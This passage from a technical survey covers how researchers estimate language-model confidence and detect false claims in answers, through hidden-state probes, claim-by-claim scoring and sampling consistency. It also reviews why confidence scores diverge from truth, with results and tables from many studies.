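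TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, was the exception in Armstrong and colleagues' results. The direction beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. A direction found from the answers alone recovered 96% of the original direction's accuracy and also worked on separate true and false statements. This suggests that the hidden states distinguish true statements from familiar false ones even when the question draws the model towards the false one. The advantage disappeared for Qwen2.5-14B, whose output had caught up. The TruthfulQA directions were also nearly perpendicular to those from the other three tests, so a probe fitted to ordinary knowledge questions would probably not have found them.

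### Is the information about the model or the question?

As with P(IK), a probe may succeed only because it recognises questions that are hard for every model. In the 2026 paper *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.881 when predicting whether a model's program would pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for a baseline using prompt length. Length is only one sign of difficulty, so the probe may still be detecting others.

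In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) used stronger baselines built from the question's words, subject and expected difficulty. On a new set of 784 questions, the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best baseline, which was within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the improvement was 21 to 25 points on two other question sets. Kazei notes that Llama 3's post-training taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, which may have strengthened the signal.

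Comparing answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as an explanation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states from early in a model's reasoning added little predictive value across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but could still be used to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. K also compares answers to the same question, so the results of Gekhman and colleagues are harder to dismiss than an ordinary AUROC.

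The text of an answer can predict whether it is correct better than probes on the model's hidden states do. When Villuri and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write its own conclusions, ten features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probes. The model's mistakes were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, which a reader could spot without access to the hidden states.

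Another test for self-knowledge is whether a second model can predict the first model's errors equally well. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each learned to predict which of their own and each other's answers were correct. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, so the strength of the predicting model mattered more than whether the answers were its own.

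Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (*Masked by Consensus*, 2026) suspected that this kind of test misses self-knowledge because models tend to fail on the same questions. In the pairs of models they studied, both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of factual questions. They trained probes on hidden states from the end of the question to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's own hidden states or another model's. They then looked separately at questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

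Across all TriviaQA questions, using a model's own hidden states instead of the best other model's changed the AUROC by between −0.010 and 0.018. On the questions where the models disagreed, using its own states raised the AUROC by 0.015 to 0.034, and the gain was statistically significant for all four models tested. The gain was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as it would if it came from recalling facts. On mathematics, a model's own states had no consistent advantage, probably because the difficulty of a calculation is visible in the problem itself.

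This is weak evidence that some information about factual correctness is specific to a model. Judging by the figures, the models' own probes averaged an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on the TriviaQA disagreements. The test also puts the other model at a disadvantage. If its hidden states reflect whether it will answer correctly itself, that signal is reversed on every question where the two models disagree, which may explain part of the small advantage of a model's own probe.

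### Correctness probes on new tasks

Probes are most useful on questions without labelled answers. Orgad and colleagues tested whether probes trained on one of ten question sets worked on the others, and most did better than chance. But little advantage remained once they subtracted the AUROC of the lowest token score, which needs no training. Their measure also favoured the probes, because it counted a probe that ranked answers backwards as a success. Transfer worked best between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts.

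Later results show a similar pattern. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe transferred between school mathematics and olympiad problems. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), transfer worked in only one direction. Probes that predict the outcome of a model's check on its own answer had an AUROC of 0.934 when trained on judging whether one sentence implies another and tested on trivia, but 0.587 with the tasks swapped.

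*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) attributes poor transfer to directions that differ between question sets, because a new probe trained on each set could find a signal there. Training on three sets improved transfer to a fourth in all five instruction-trained models tested. For Mistral-7B, the gains were 42 and 33 points on two new sets. More varied training questions may therefore be the best remedy for a narrow probe.

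A probe's accuracy also depends on its input. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of input on seven question sets. Raw hidden states were among the best when the training and test questions came from the same set, and 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough for useful results. Hidden states lost much of this advantage when the probe was tested on a different type of task. More compact inputs, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens or a measure of how much the hidden states vary, kept more of their accuracy. More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones.

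Srey and colleagues then applied probes trained on short questions to individual claims in longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. The best probes did about as well on average as methods that needed no training, including semantic entropy with five samples, and they needed only one generated text. But performance varied widely among the probes, and some were close to chance on particular subjects.

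## How is a long answer scored claim by claim?

A chatbot's biography of someone may contain about 25 claims, some true and some false. With only one confidence score for the whole text, a reader can't tell which claims to doubt. Researchers therefore split long answers into single claims and score each one.

### From text to claims

The process has four steps:

1. Split the text into claims. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Hallu Entity*, give the example of a ChatGPT biography that begins "Lanny Flaherty is an American actor born on December 18, 1949". A language model can turn this into three claims, about his nationality, his profession and his date of birth.
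2. Make each claim stand alone. "He has appeared in numerous films" needs Flaherty's name in place of "He".
3. Connect each claim to evidence of the model's confidence. This can be the tokens that express the claim in the original text, or other answers that the model gives to the same prompt.
4. Turn that evidence into a score.

Language models now do the first step well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the original text, and the model missed only three. It failed more often at making claims stand alone, as 13 of the 410 made no sense without the surrounding text.

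It isn't always clear how finely to split an answer into claims. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) includes the extracted claim that a man "was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan", which contains both a year and a place. If only the year is wrong, a single score for the claim can't show that.

Matching claims to tokens causes other problems. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, used a language model to list the words that express each claim. For about 5% of the claims written by Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, the matching model gave no list or listed words that weren't in the text, so the researchers excluded those claims. One word can also belong to several claims. If a word belongs to both a reliable and an unreliable claim, their system doesn't highlight it.

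### Claim-conditioned probability

Even when we know which tokens express a claim, their probabilities reflect more than doubt about the fact. Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. After "She was born in", a model may be unsure whether to give a place or a year, whether to write "New York" or "NYC", and whether the city was New York or Boston. Only the third kind bears on whether the claim is true.

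Their score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), tries to remove the other two. For each word, they take the ten most probable alternatives at that position, including the word itself. They put each alternative in place of the word and have an entailment model compare the result with the original. If the new version implies the original, it has the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, it makes a different claim of the same type. If the verdict is neutral, it is a different type of claim, and they ignore it. The score is

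CCP(word) = Σ p(same meaning) / [ Σ p(same meaning) + Σ p(contradicting) ]

Here is an invented example in which the model writes "New York":

| Alternative | Probability | Verdict | Counts in numerator | Counts in denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.40 | same meaning | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| NYC | 0.20 | same meaning | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Boston | 0.20 | contradicting | – | 0.20 |
| 1958 | 0.20 | neutral | – | – |
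| **Total** | 1.00 | | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The CCP is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, although the raw probability of "New York" is 0.40. When the model names a birthplace here, it names New York 75% of the time.

A claim's score is the product of its words' CCPs. Function words such as "she" and "in" count as 1. If "born" has a CCP of 0.96 and "New York" has 0.75, the claim that she was born in New York scores 0.96 × 0.75 = 0.72. This score is still a probability of what the model will write, so a model that has learned the wrong birthplace can give the false claim a score near 1.

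The method also depends on how the entailment model classifies the alternatives. "America" neither implies nor contradicts "New York", so its probability would be excluded even though it also names a birthplace. The classifications depend on how much context the model gets. Fadeeva and colleagues normally give it only the earlier words of the same claim. When they gave it everything earlier in the sentence, it classified too many alternatives as having the same meaning, and the AUROC for Vicuna 13B fell from 0.66 to 0.59.

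The main test used biographies of 100 famous people. For English, the labels came from FActScore, a tool that looks up Wikipedia text and asks a language model whether the text supports each claim. For the other languages, people labelled a smaller number of claims. The table gives AUROC.

| Model and language | CCP | Product of token probabilities | Highest token entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
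| Mistral 7B, English | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna 13B, English | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Jais 13B, English | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, English | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Yi 6B, Chinese | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Jais 13B, Arabic | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Vikhr 7B, Russian | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

CCP performed best in every row, but its lead was sometimes tiny and its AUROC never exceeded 0.71. OpenAI disclosed only five alternatives per token, which may explain part of the weak result for GPT-3.5. With Vicuna, using five alternatives instead of ten lowered AUROC by about 0.02. CCP added only 3% to 8% to the time needed to write and score the biographies, not counting the time spent extracting claims.

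### Support from other long answers

Researchers can instead have the model answer the same prompt several more times and use an entailment model to check whether each new answer supports the claim. With m extra answers, the score is

support(claim) = (1/m) Σⱼ P(answer j implies the claim)

This resembles SelfCheckGPT, but it scores single claims instead of sentences.

The score depends on how we treat answers that don't mention the claim. Suppose the claim is that a woman was born in New York. Of five other biographies of her, three say New York, one says Boston and one gives no birthplace. If the entailment model puts nearly all its probability on the right label for each biography, the support is about 3/5 = 0.6. Counting every answer that doesn't contradict the claim gives about 4/5 = 0.8. *LUQ* instead divides the probability of "implies" by the combined probability of "implies" and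 "contradicts". For the biography without a birthplace, both probabilities are tiny, so the result means little.

Bouchard and colleagues compared these versions and several other methods on five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. The prompts asked for 500 biographies and for facts about 400 chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model wrote ten extra answers per prompt. Plain support had the highest AUROC of the three versions for every model on both sets of prompts. This suggests that a claim is less likely to be true if the other answers leave it out.

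The table shows the range of AUROC across the five models, using the best version of each method for each model.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Support from other answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph of claims and answers | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Consistency of answers to a question about the claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

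The graph method collects the claims from all the answers and links each claim to every answer that supports it. One version, closeness centrality, gives a claim a high score if short paths connect it to the other claims and answers. It was never more than 0.01 better than plain support, and it needs about three times as many calls to a language model, because the model must split every extra answer into claims and merge them with the rest.

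Plain support also needs only a few extra sampled answers. Going from one to three raised its AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five added less than 0.01. Scoring whole sentences worked less well, probably because a sentence contained about five claims on average and could mix true and false ones. The best sentence-level AUROC for any model was 0.716.

The scores can also be used to edit an answer. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. But the filter also removed about 27 correct claims for every 100 original claims, since 72 were correct before and about 45 were left after. The support scores are less useful as probabilities, because their ECE on biographies was between 0.10 and 0.15. Some of the graph scores had an ECE above 0.6.

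### Asking the model about each claim

Asking the model directly whether each claim is true is simpler. This method, P(True), had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.61 in Fadeeva and colleagues' English tests. It did better in Chinese, where it nearly matched CCP. In Bouchard and colleagues' comparison, more recent models stated their confidence in each claim. These stated confidences were more informative than guessing but clearly less informative than support from other answers.

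A less direct approach is to turn the claim into a question, have the model answer it several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy test on GPT-4 biographies worked this way. This approach was the weakest in the newer comparison, and Bouchard and colleagues use the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor to explain why. Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, and disagreement between them isn't a sign of error. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but reveals the answer. Farquhar and colleagues used larger units that could contain several claims, which may be why questions worked better for them.

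Fan and colleagues use questions in addition to sample support because long answers can be consistently wrong. In their example, a model gets a historical figure's profession wrong and invents a life story to fit it. Its other biographies of the same person repeat the mistake, so the false claims look well supported. But when the model is asked in a separate conversation only about the profession, it gives inconsistent answers.

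Interrogative uncertainty quantification (IUQ) starts with five long answers. The model splits them into claims, writes up to three questions about each claim and answers each question several times without seeing the long text. It then estimates how many of these short answers contradict the claim or the claims before it. A contradiction counts against the claim and also against later claims, with less weight the further away they are. IUQ combines this measure with the share of long answers that support the claim.

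The test used six models, 50 people for the biographies and 50 other topics. These are the average AUROCs:

| Score | Biographies | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| CCP (five models) | 0.651 | 0.533 |
| Entropy of the short answers | 0.705 | 0.600 |
| Support from other long answers | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Graph (closeness centrality) | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

The short answers alone were a weak guide, as in Bouchard and colleagues' comparison, but they added some information to sample support. The gain over support alone was 0.03 on biographies and 0.02 on other topics. Most of it came from the questions, since removing the effect on later claims lowered the average by less than 0.01 for the four models tested. IUQ used about 47% more tokens than the graph method, which already uses many. CCP did poorly, but this test used newer and mostly larger models than the CCP paper did.

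### Scoring names, dates and other spans

A reader may want to see the doubtful words marked in the text. Yeh and colleagues built a test for this from 157 ChatGPT biographies. They divided the text into short units such as "American" or "December 18, 1949", which they call entities. GPT-4o used FActScore's verdicts on the claims to label the entities, and people then checked and corrected the labels. Of the 18,785 entities, 15% were false.

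They ran 17 language models on the biographies and averaged each model's token scores over each entity. Scores that used only the probability or entropy of individual tokens flagged too many entities. Names and numbers are hard to predict even when they are right, so these scores often flag correct ones. CCP also tended to flag too many entities, especially in biographies with many errors.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. The average biography had 120 entities, about 18 of them false. If a score flags 12 of the false entities and 30% of the 102 true ones, it produces about 43 flags, and only 28% of them are correct.

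Duan and colleagues' relevance weighting caused the opposite problem. Deleting either "Santa" or "Cruz" from "Santa Cruz" barely changes the sentence's measured meaning, so both words get little weight and the score misses errors in the name. Focus, which passes uncertainty from earlier words to later ones, had the best balance but sometimes penalised true entities for the uncertainty of earlier words.

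All the methods performed poorly on biographies in which fewer than 10% of the entities were false. Their best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of false entities caught, was about 0.2. Flagging every entity in a text where 10% are false would give 0.18.

These results are limited because the models being tested didn't generate the biographies. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that such a design biases the evaluation, since a model's probabilities for text from another source may differ a lot from those for its own output. A low probability may mean only that the model would have generated other words or facts.

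Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, trained a probe that finds the spans and scores them at the same time. It has about 25 million parameters, reads hidden states from three layers and predicts where each claim starts and ends and how uncertain it is. Like semantic entropy probes, it learns to predict the result of sampling from a single answer. For each training prompt, the model wrote one main answer and 20 others. A language model then judged whether each of the 20 supported, contradicted or did not mention each claim in the main answer. The training label is

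u = contradicting answers / (supporting answers + contradicting answers)

If 12 answers support a claim, 3 contradict it and 5 don't mention it, then u = 3/15 = 0.2. Unlike plain support, this label isn't affected by how often answers omit the claim.

For five models, the probe predicted whether u was at least 0.5 with an AUROC of 0.908 to 0.944. These values are much higher than the other figures in this section, but they measure how well the probe predicts disagreement between samples, not how well it predicts whether claims are true.

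A separate test on Qwen3-14B is better evidence about truth. Five people judged 2,000 spans, and 18.6% were false. Removing the 20% that the probe scored as most uncertain lowered the error rate among the rest to 10.5%. A simpler probe, which was given the correct span boundaries, lowered it to 12.8%, and token entropy lowered it to 15.2%. The first probe adds less than 3% to the model's running time, but it must be trained separately for each model.

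Human judges rated 22.3% of the spans with high disagreement as true, so high disagreement does not always mean that a claim is false. Like semantic entropy, u is zero when all the samples repeat the same false claim.

### Where the true and false labels come from

To test any of these scores, researchers need to know which claims are true. People can check the claims by hand, but a long answer contains many of them, and every model writes different ones. FActScore automates this checking, but it only checks whether Wikipedia text supports a claim, so it may mark a true claim as unsupported when the text it finds doesn't mention it.

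Fadeeva and colleagues compared FActScore with human annotators on 100 of Vicuna's claims and found it was right on 77.2%. It rejected a true claim that Werner Heisenberg became director of the Max Planck Institute, and it accepted a false one that Vincent van Gogh was a pastor. Some disagreements are harder to settle because the claim is partly a matter of opinion, such as "Sagan was a prolific writer", which the annotators marked as false. Bouchard and colleagues leave subjective claims out of their tests for this reason.

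Newer checking models agree with each other more often. Bouchard and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label their claims and had GPT-4o check samples of 400. The two models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims and 82% to 85% of sentences, depending on which model wrote them. This suggests the labels are consistent, but two models that rely on the same reference text can make the same mistake.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, calculated how label errors affect AUROC. If a share ε of the labels is wrong at random and the two classes are equally common, then

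measured AUROC = A − ε(2A − 1)

where A is the true AUROC. With 10% of the labels wrong, a perfect score appears to have an AUROC of 0.90, and a true 0.80 appears as 0.74. Random errors therefore make good scores look worse and shrink the differences between them, but on average they don't change which score comes first.

Label errors that are correlated with the confidence score are more serious because they can change the order. For example, a model may give low confidence to a true claim about an obscure person, and FActScore may reject the claim because Wikipedia doesn't mention it. The label error then makes the confidence score look better than it is.

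CCP and FActScore may tend to be wrong about the same claims, and Fadeeva and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. On the 100 claims, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78 with human labels. If FActScore's errors were random, the formula would predict an AUROC of about 0.65 with FActScore's labels, but the measured value was 0.74. With so few claims, the difference may be chance, and the formula assumes equal numbers of true and false claims, which this sample didn't have. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in AUROC between claim scores are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

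On the same 100 claims, of which only about 30 were false, CCP had a higher AUROC than FActScore itself (0.78 compared with 0.72), even though FActScore could consult Wikipedia. The comparison favours CCP, because FActScore gave only yes-or-no verdicts while CCP could rank claims on a continuous scale.

Amit and colleagues avoid uncertain labels by using tasks with exactly one correct long answer. Their main results cover six tasks: two kinds of matrix calculation, predicting the output of a program, logical deduction, replacing DNA letters with their complements, and listing all the words in a passage that belong to one category. A program computes the right answer and compares it with the model's output unit by unit. In a matrix, for example, each number is a unit and each row is a line.

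They tested more than 50 models, mainly with scores based on token probabilities and with stated confidence. The token-based scores were significantly better, and the sum of log-probabilities ranked units best. But for many models, the AUROC within a single answer was only 0.45 to 0.7. Ranking lines worked better than ranking single units. Models that reason before answering made fewer errors, but their confidence scores were worse at identifying the remaining errors.

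The AUROC within a single answer is the relevant figure for finding errors in one text. When researchers pool claims from many answers, a score can do well by rating claims about famous people above claims about obscure ones, without identifying the false claims in any one biography. Manakul and colleagues' results suggested that sampling has this weakness.

The exact labels can be misleading because the program compares units by position. If a model leaves out one letter of a DNA sequence, many of the later letters count as wrong even if the model translated each of them correctly. The model may be rightly confident in those letters, which would make its scores look worse than they are. When Amit and colleagues aligned the sequences before comparing them, measured accuracy rose, especially on the logic task. The tasks also require calculation or copying rather than recall of facts, so a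 score that fails on matrix entries might still work on the claims in a biography.

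## Why do confidence scores part from the facts?

A confidence score can fail to match the facts because it describes the model's behaviour and only stands in for correctness. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call such cases proxy failure in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, where they computed confidence from token entropy. One model answered "Nitrogen" with a confidence of 0.89 when asked which element makes up about 20% of the atmosphere, though the correct answer is oxygen. It had a confidence of only 0.17 in "Lord Alan Sugar", the correct answer to a question about a businessman who joined the House of Lords in 2009. *Position* similarly criticises most methods for measuring how well a model's answers agree with one another.

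These failures have several causes, and each one defeats different methods.

### Falsehoods that look like remembered facts

Texts about the atmosphere often mention nitrogen, which may be why the model gave that answer so confidently. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that errors like this come from the same internal process as correct recall. For example, "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together, so a model may write that Obama was born in Chicago instead of Honolulu. The association it recalls is real, but it isn't about his birthplace. For a little-known person such as Brenda Johnston, the model has nothing to recall and produces a plausible city.

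Cheang and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 factual prompts. To test how much each answer depended on the name in the prompt, they blocked attention to the name and measured the change in the output probabilities. They called an error "associated" if this change was larger than the average for correct answers. They found 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 other errors.

Existing detection methods separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.48 to 0.69. Similarly, a model trained to refuse questions it would otherwise get wrong did so for 82% of the unassociated errors but only 33% of the associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the result is true.

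The sorting method guarantees some resemblance between associated errors and correct answers, because both depend on attention to the name. But disturbing the hidden states at the name and the last token also affected the two groups in similar ways, and this test played no part in the sorting.

Associated errors made up 16% of all errors in this test, but they may make up a larger share of the errors users see. For the people and things with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were other errors. For those with the fewest views, the figures were 1% and 94%. A score that works well on obscure subjects may therefore do much worse on the subjects people usually ask about.

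Armstrong and colleagues found a direction that separates true answers from popular misconceptions, but a probe trained mostly on errors about obscure subjects could miss it.

### Certain errors on questions the model can answer

A model may also be confidently wrong about a question that it answers correctly in another prompt. To find such cases, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then put an introduction before each one. One introduction was a child's request for help with a school project. The other was a story in which a student, Alice, asks her friend Bob test questions. The researchers kept the questions that the model now got wrong.

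They measured certainty by the first token's probability, by its lead over the second most probable token and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) later put this share at 9% to 43% in *HACK*.

Any imperfect threshold will put some errors on the wrong side, so these percentages alone don't establish a separate kind of error. Comparing the two introductions gives better evidence. With Llama on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that produced a high-certainty error under at least one introduction did so under both, compared with an overlap of only 3.6% for random sets of errors of the same size. High-certainty errors therefore seem to be tied to particular questions.

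The story about Alice and Bob is a weaker test than the child's request. In the story, Alice is smarter and Bob only needs to pass, so a model might give Bob a wrong answer to suit the story. That is a less plausible explanation for a wrong answer to the child, because there the model is just supposed to help.

*HACK* also checks whether the models had the knowledge. Shifting their internal activations to make answers more factual removed up to 22% of errors on questions they could answer elsewhere, but less than 8% on questions they could not.

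In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sort errors by a similar test. They ask each question in 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and five sampling settings. If the model answers any version correctly, the error is recoverable. If it never does and never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues use that word instead for wrong answers that vary with the random seed.

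With so many attempts, a lucky guess can make an error count as recoverable. Gemma answered the typical recoverable question correctly on only 17% of the paraphrases, and Llama on 13%. Even so, the categories showed that existing detection methods gave higher error scores to questions on which the model openly expressed uncertainty than to questions on which it was confidently wrong. This is a weakness because a reader can already see expressed uncertainty in the text. For confident errors that no rephrasing fixed, signals from the hidden states were more informative than those from the output.

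### When every sample agrees

Semantic entropy misses any error that every sample repeats. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, measured how often this happens on seven sets of tasks, usually with ten samples per question. Among the questions that a model got wrong, the samples formed a single group in 39% of cases on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and in 99% on summaries of synthetic financial texts.

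The grouping method probably explains part of the 99%. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity between vectors that represent whole answers, rather than with an entailment model. Two summaries that differ in one figure can have nearly identical vectors, so the program may put them in the same group. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.492 on the summaries, while an entropy computed directly from the same similarities, without grouping, reached 0.750. So the summaries differed in informative ways that the grouping hid. On AmbigQA the change was much smaller, from 0.623 to 0.629.

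Token probabilities can catch some of the errors that sampling misses. When all the samples agreed, the typical wrong answer had higher token uncertainty than the typical right one on six of the seven sets. But depending on the set, between 21% and 56% of these wrong answers had lower token uncertainty than the median right answer, compared with about 50% for an uninformative score.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) defined repeated errors more strictly. They counted an error as self-consistent only if the model's greedy answer and 15 samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, all implied one another. They then tested how well several methods separated correct answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from errors that varied between samples. The table gives each method's AUROC on TriviaQA.

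| Method | Llama 3.1-8B, repeated errors | Llama 3.1-8B, varying errors | Qwen2.5-14B, repeated errors | Qwen2.5-14B, varying errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on other questions | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
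| Same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. If every error has an entropy near zero, a correct answer can at best tie with an error. The drop in the other methods' performance is more informative, because they don't compare samples. The probes may look better here than they would in practice, since each was trained only on the kind of error it had to detect.

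Self-consistent errors may become a larger share of all errors as models improve. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

Two models seldom repeat the same error. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. We would expect more overlap if most of these errors came from misconceptions common in web text, although the Llama model's much larger size may also reduce the overlap. A second model can therefore help. In the last row of the table, another model reads the answer, and a probe on its hidden states contributes to the score.

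### How one false claim leads to the next

In a long answer, every claim becomes part of the text the model uses to predict what comes next. If a biography wrongly describes its subject as a surgeon, a sentence about the hospital where she operated becomes more likely because it fits the earlier text, even though it is also false.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the share of claims that were false after a false claim with the share that were false after a true one. The ratio of the first share to the second rose from 1.08 in Qwen3-0.6B to 1.71 in Qwen3-8B. In the 8B model, about 29% of claims that followed a true claim were false, which implies about 50% for claims that followed a false one.

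Part of the rise in the ratio is arithmetic. In the 0.6B model, 74% of claims were false even after a true claim, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.35. But the difference between the two rates also grew, from about 6 percentage points to about 21. Despite the paper's title, the larger model was more accurate overall. On one set of prompts, 65% of its claims had support, compared with 37% for the smallest model.

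False claims could also cluster because some subjects are harder than others. Chakrabarti therefore looked only at answers containing both true and false claims, and the effect remained. This doesn't fully rule out difficulty as the cause, since neighbouring claims may concern the same obscure part of someone's life.

An intervention gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. While a model was writing, Chakrabarti compared its token probabilities with those of a stronger model. He lowered the probability of tokens on which the two models' disagreement was far from its average at that point, without changing that average. Doing this only between a false claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. The stronger model may still have contributed some knowledge, because its probabilities determined which tokens became less likely.

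Token entropy rises only briefly with these errors. After increasing at the start of the first false claim, it fell by half within one token, while the disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to fall by half. Semantic entropy was also 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a run. Across the four models tested, there were nearly four times as many of these later errors as first errors, so a score based on the model's uncertainty is least sensitive to the most common kind of error.

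### Misleading context

False text supplied by someone else can have a similar effect. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 3,000 questions. Each model answered with no supporting passage, with a correct passage, and with a passage that GPT-4.1 mini had rewritten to contain plausible falsehoods. The researchers sampled 15 answers in each condition.

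With the misleading passages, many questions got a wrong answer in nearly every sample. Zhou and colleagues examined questions that a model answered correctly in more than 60% of samples without a passage but in fewer than 40% with the misleading one. The model's uncertainty stayed low when the passage was added, so neither token scores nor agreement between samples would have given much warning of the errors.

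In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was asked who the president of the United States was. Without context, the first token "Joe" had a raw score of 30.6 and the runner-up had 25.9. When the question followed a statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, "Ol", the first token of "Oliver", scored 45.3 and the runner-up scored 32.0. Applying the softmax to the five tokens listed in the example gives "Joe" a probability of about 0.98 in the first case and "Ol" almost exactly 1 in the second.

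Their uncertainty measure is open to an objection. If a₁ to a_K are the K highest raw scores, it is

K / Σ (aₖ + 1)

For the five listed tokens, this uncertainty measure falls from 0.045 without context to 0.033 with the false statement. Adding 10 to every raw score would also lower the measure without changing any token probability, so a low value does not necessarily mean that the model strongly prefers one answer.

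The model's behaviour is reasonable if its task is to answer from the passage. A good confidence score should rise when the prompt includes a relevant article, as P(IK) did, but a false article can raise it too. The score then reflects how well the answer fits the supplied text, so it is only as reliable as that text.

### Questions with more than one good answer

The opposite failure happens when a model has low confidence in answers that are all acceptable. If someone asks for one component of the fire triangle, a model might answer heat, fuel and oxygen in a third of its samples each. Every answer is right, but the semantic entropy is 1.10 nats. The entropy would be the same if the model split its samples evenly among three dates for a battle, at least two of which must be wrong.

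Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why entropy works for questions with one right answer but not for those with several. They describe the right answers by a distribution p*, and the model's answers, grouped by meaning, by a distribution p. They measure the model's lack of knowledge as

KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*(a) log [p*(a) / p(a)], summed over the answers a

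When a question has only one right answer, this reduces to −log p(right answer). High entropy then guarantees a high value. For example, if no answer has a probability above 0.5, the right one doesn't either, so the value is at least log 2, or about 0.69. Low entropy usually goes with a low value if the model's average loss is small and the model is often certain. The value can still be high for a single question, because a model can be certain and wrong.

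These connections no longer hold when a question has several right answers. Suppose the model spreads its probability over K answers. If the true distribution p* is identical to the model's, the value is zero. If p* puts all its probability on the model's least likely answer, the value is at least log K, because the model gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so no score computed from it alone can distinguish them. On two sets of questions with several right answers, Tomov and colleagues found that existing methods did little better than guessing.

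Their measure is stricter than a test of truth. They estimate p* by counting how often facts appear together in text, which gives 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that always answers "heat" gives zero probability to the other two, so its score on this measure is infinite, even though everything it writes is true. The results therefore describe how well a model matches a distribution of answers. For someone checking a single claim, disagreement between samples is evidence of error only if the answers can't all be right.

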